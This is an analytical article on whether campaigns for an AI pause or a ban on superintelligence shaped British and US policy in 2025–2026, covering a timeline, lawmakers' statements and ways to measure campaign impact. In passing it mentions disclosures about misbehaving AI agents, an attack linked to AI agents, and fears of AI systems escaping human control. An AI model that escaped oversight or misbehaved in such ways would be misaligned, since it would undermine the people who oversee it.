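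After the vote, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Win rates are poor evidence of what the groups' spending achieved, because political groups often back candidates who would have won anyway, and Democrats did well almost everywhere.

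On 3 November, voters in ten states voted directly on 41 local data-centre measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The news site Capital B found only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

The campaigns against superintelligence have had no victories comparable to those of local campaigns against data centers. A town can refuse a data center without a treaty, and its residents know how it would affect their bills. But a company that loses one site can look for another. Enough refusals would make computing power scarcer and more expensive, which would slow AI somewhat but wouldn't make anyone safer from the models that companies train elsewhere.

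### Which changes came from campaigning

| Date | Campaigning | Incidents and new capabilities | Policy and company moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–November 2023 | Pause letter | GPT-4, about two weeks earlier | No laboratory pauses; Britain hosts the first AI safety summit |
| August–November 2025 | Letter to Google DeepMind; hunger strikes; Statement on Superintelligence | Gemini 3 Pro | British institute tests Gemini 3 Pro before release |
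| January–March 2026 | Lords debate; marches in London and San Francisco | Routine releases of stronger models | Hassabis supports a pause if everyone joins; British minister makes no commitment |
| June–July 2026 | Employees' letter | New Anthropic and OpenAI models; Hugging Face attack | US officials restrict both companies' models |
| September 2026 | Letter from 70 lawmakers; San Francisco rally | Amodei says AI is speeding up AI research | Ban bills in London and Washington; British government rejects Sobel's; White House Accord |
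| October 2026 | American walkout; Commons debate | More disclosures about misbehaving agents | British plans for responding to AI incidents |
| November 2026 | PauseAI rally | Outside report that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed | Anthropic delays a model; Burnham calls for human control |

The restrictions of June and July 2026 came closest to an enforced slowdown, and the models' capabilities explain them better than campaigning does. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities, as Nolan reports. The restrictions came before the employees' letter, and the administration that imposed them has little sympathy for a pause.

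British ministers and MPs have often stated their reasons, which makes those reasons easier to check. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough "in light of this incident" [the Hugging Face attack] (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 12 October Narayan announced stronger government cyber defences and a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. He gave the agents' growing autonomy as a reason (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). These measures fell short of the ban that campaigners had asked for.

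Burnham's statement of 30 November has several possible causes. He quoted a letter that had arrived the day before from the AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models. Liam Byrne, who had asked the question, says that his committee had set out many of the same principles in a report two weeks earlier (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Britain had also changed prime ministers since the refusal in January. The lawmakers' September letter may have given Burnham the idea of seeking an agreement through the G20, but he was about to chair it and would probably have thought of that anyway.

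Campaigners have a stronger claim to credit for the ban bills and the parliamentary debates, because dozens of politicians rarely agree on the wording of a letter unless someone has drafted it and contacted them. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, attributes the push for the bills to growing fears that AI systems would escape human control. Most plausibly, accidents made politicians want to act, and campaigners gave them a proposal to support.

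### How to measure the difference

ControlAI could test whether its briefings work by briefing a randomly chosen half of the 650 MPs first and the rest later. If 10% of the briefed MPs then signed a letter, compared with 5% of the others, the trial would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. MPs talk to one another, so the briefings would also influence some of the comparison group, and the trial would understate their effect. Political scientists have run such trials before. In one, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned Michigan legislators to receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and reported in 2015 that the calls raised support by about 12 percentage points. A ban on superintelligence would meet far stronger opposition than an anti-bullying bill.

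A trial of briefings can't show whether campaigning changes what a government does. Comparing countries could help, because news of the Hugging Face attack reached all of them at once, while ControlAI and PauseAI are much stronger in some than in others. If, for example, support for a ban rose by six percentage points among British legislators and by four in similar countries with hardly any campaign, the attack could account for four points of the British rise and campaigning might explain the other two. Miller has considered such a comparison and warns of "a million confounders". Britain also has Google DeepMind's headquarters and the largest government AI testing institute, so its politicians might have paid more attention anyway. Internal government papers would resolve some of the remaining doubt if officials recorded what prompted each proposal.

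### Do calls for a ban hurt milder regulation?

Some people who want AI regulated think the campaigns are doing harm. Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that safety advocates should not build a popular movement, because they would lose control of its message and lose credibility with policymakers. Many marchers in February had other aims, which gives his argument some support. A minister who wants to avoid regulation can also treat everyone who proposes it as a prohibitionist, and Narayan's complaint about "doomerism" could have that effect.

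But Narayan was calling for a middle ground between "doomerism" and "boomerism", and the position of that middle depends on how extreme the two sides are. Campaigners reply that a serious proposal for a ban makes compulsory testing look moderate. The Lords debate is a small example. Hunt's motion gave Tarassenko the occasion for a speech in which he rejected the moratorium but asked the government to consult on giving the AI Security Institute legal powers to make companies open their models for testing.

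Hunt replied that a firm limit can help an industry. In the 1980s the Warnock committee proposed that British scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep embryos alive for only two days. Hunt credits the rule with calming public fears and giving British fertility research an advantage. However, the rule allowed nearly all existing research to continue, whereas a halt on frontier AI would stop work that companies are already doing and selling.

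PauseAI itself treats the two aims as compatible. It supports stronger liability for AI developers as well as a pause, and in its letter to Google DeepMind it asked only that the company keep its existing promises.
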